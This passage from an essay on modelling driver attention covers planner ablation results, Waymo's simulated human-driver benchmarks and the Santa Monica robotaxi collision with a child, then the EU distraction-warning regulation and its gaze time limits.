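| None, coarse summary only | 88.2 |
| Random parts, as many as along the path | 83.2 |
| Everything | 90.2 |
| Parts along each path | 94.2 |

Examining the images along the path worked better than examining them everywhere, although on another dataset it covered only about an eighth as much of the images. Sun and colleagues suggest that giving every candidate path the same detail dilutes the evidence that distinguishes one path from another. The detail helped more when it was used only to score the final paths (a score of 92.6) than when it was used only to adjust them (90.4).

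The same method improved two existing planners by 0.7 and 2.0 points. These gains are smaller than the 6.0 points for GGDriver, partly because one planner already scored 93.1 without the method. The additional processing took about 12 milliseconds.

GGDriver scores well above FocusDrive (94.2 against 91.1), but this does not show that geometry is a better guide than human judgement, because GGDriver also uses four cameras instead of one and chooses among 64 paths with a scorer trained on the benchmark's own scores. To compare the guides fairly, researchers would have to train the same planner separately with each one: recorded gaze, an annotator's choices, software proposals and the planned path.

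Human gaze might be most useful for things outside the planned path. At the junction without traffic lights, the corridor for a left turn would probably include the pedestrian at the kerb of the road the car is about to enter. It might not include a motorcycle still some way up the busier road, which a human driver would turn to look for. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that GGDriver receives only coarse information about anything outside all its candidate paths. Its weakest skill in CARLA driving tests was giving way, which is consistent with this limitation, but nobody has tested whether adding human gaze would help.

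### Judging a robotaxi against a simulated human

A model of a human driver can also help judge an automated vehicle after a near miss or a collision. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, simulates the conflict with a modelled human driving and compares the outcomes. Waymo (2022) described using a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict") in this way when evaluating new software.

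In 2026 Waymo introduced the Reference Driver, Schumann and colleagues' active inference model, as its new benchmark. The company compares it to a crash-test dummy for behaviour. NIEON focuses on when a person would respond, while the Reference Driver also chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. It doesn't need people to annotate each scenario, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of them.

Waymo describes the Reference Driver as a careful, competent human. Neither simulated driver ever looks away from the conflict, so both set a higher standard of attention than an ordinary driver, who sometimes looks at a phone or checks the wrong side of the road.

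### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that vehicle and a large SUV in front of it. The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was travelling in the other direction at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet away. The girl reported minor injuries.

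Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the robotaxi slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy of one at 14 mph. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed but does not name it. It may well have been NIEON, because the statement came out before Waymo announced the Reference Driver.

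In Waymo's published work, the simulated human driver, NIEON, behaves the same way as the automated vehicle until the conflict begins. If Waymo used that method here, the simulated driver also approached the queue at 17 mph. The result would then show how well the robotaxi braked once the girl appeared, but not whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a child appears 8 metres ahead, and a driver needs 0.9 seconds to start braking and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. At 17 mph, the car travels 6.8 metres before it starts to brake and hits the child at about 14 mph. At 12 mph, the same driver stops about a metre short of the child.

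Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, makes this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Koopman argues that a careful, competent driver would have avoided the need for a panic stop by adapting to the chaos of the school drop-off or taking another route. Koopman also notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

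Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* extends the point to other collisions that companies call unavoidable. Waymo's statement did not use that word about the Santa Monica collision, but a comparison that begins when the child appears encourages a similar conclusion because it takes the car's earlier behaviour as given.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating the same issue in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The investigation covers whether the vehicle exercised appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the children around it, and how Waymo intends its vehicles to behave near schools. *Better Than Whom?*, an essay in the newsletter Changing Lanes, makes the same distinction between reacting quickly and driving with enough caution.

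### Who chooses the benchmark

Waymo chose the human model, applied it to its own collision and published the result, which gives it considerable influence over the standard it has to meet. The result depends on the model's settings, on how the company reconstructs the child's movements, and on when the simulated driver can first see her. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the child did before she emerged. Outsiders can't check the 14 mph figure without that kind of information.

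The research behind Waymo's Reference Driver was peer-reviewed, and Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use. Academics can run the model, change its settings and publish their own benchmark results. Waymo also says it is working with regulators and standards organisations to agree on how to use such models.

Open code makes flaws in the model much easier to find. For example, researchers could test whether its result changes with the collision penalty, which Schumann and colleagues found to be a sensitive setting. But the code does not contain the facts of any particular collision, and it would not reproduce the Santa Monica figure if that came from another model. A non-commercial licence may also limit its use by rival companies or paid consultants. An independent body could address most of these concerns by choosing the model and settings in advance and applying them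 to every company's collisions.

The Reference Driver might also address Koopman's objection, since Waymo says it can represent a driver who anticipates risks and avoids conflicts. For the Santa Monica case, the simulation would have to start before the robotaxi reached the queue, and the simulated driver would have to expect, with some probability, that a child might run out. The modeller would choose that probability, and it would largely determine how careful the simulated driver is, as in Engström and colleagues' simulation of a hidden pedestrian. Schumann and colleagues tested reactions to vehicles already in view, so their results don't show what probability to use near a school.

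### What the EU distraction warning measures

Most automated features in private cars still require a person to watch the road. Since July 2024, newly approved types of car in the European Union have needed a system that warns a distracted driver, and since July 2026 all new cars have needed one. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590 sets out what the system must do.

The system has to monitor the driver's gaze and issue a warning when it stays too long in a defined area low in the cabin, where a driver might be holding a phone. The limit is 6 seconds at speeds from 20 to 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds above that. A car can travel a long way in that time:

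| Speed | Time limit | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres |
| 51 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 50 metres |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |

The shorter limit at higher speeds agrees with Senders's finding that drivers tolerate less time without sight of the road as they go faster, but a single step at 50 km/h only crudely approximates that relationship. The limits are also longer than the 0.5 to 1.6 seconds drivers normally try to spend on a glance inside the car, so the rule targets unusually long lapses rather than every risky glance.

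The regulation does not require a model of where the driver should look. It assumes only that a driver in a moving car should not look down for long. The required measurement does not depend on the traffic, the next manoeuvre or who has right of way, so the same look gets the same time limit on an empty motorway and beside a school.

The rule does not require a warning for the driver who waits at the junction, watches the busier road and never looks at the pedestrian, because the car is standing still. Even if the car were moving fast enough, the rule would not require one, because the driver is looking at the road rather than low in the cabin. A driver who stared at the billboard would not be looking low in the cabin either.

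A more ambitious system could combine the gaze camera with the car's view of the road. It could keep a separate estimate of uncertainty for each side road, mirror and pedestrian, as the soft barrier model does for its three tasks, and warn the driver about any they hadn't checked for too long. A learned gaze map would be less suitable on its own, because it predicts where drivers usually look, and drivers often fail to look again after they begin to pull out.

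The simple rule has practical advantages over such a system. A testing authority can check it with a stopwatch and a few gaze positions, without deciding what a driver should look at on every street. A system that required a direct look at every hazard would also give false warnings, since drivers can monitor some things with peripheral vision, and it would not help a driver who looked at a motorcycle and then forgot it.
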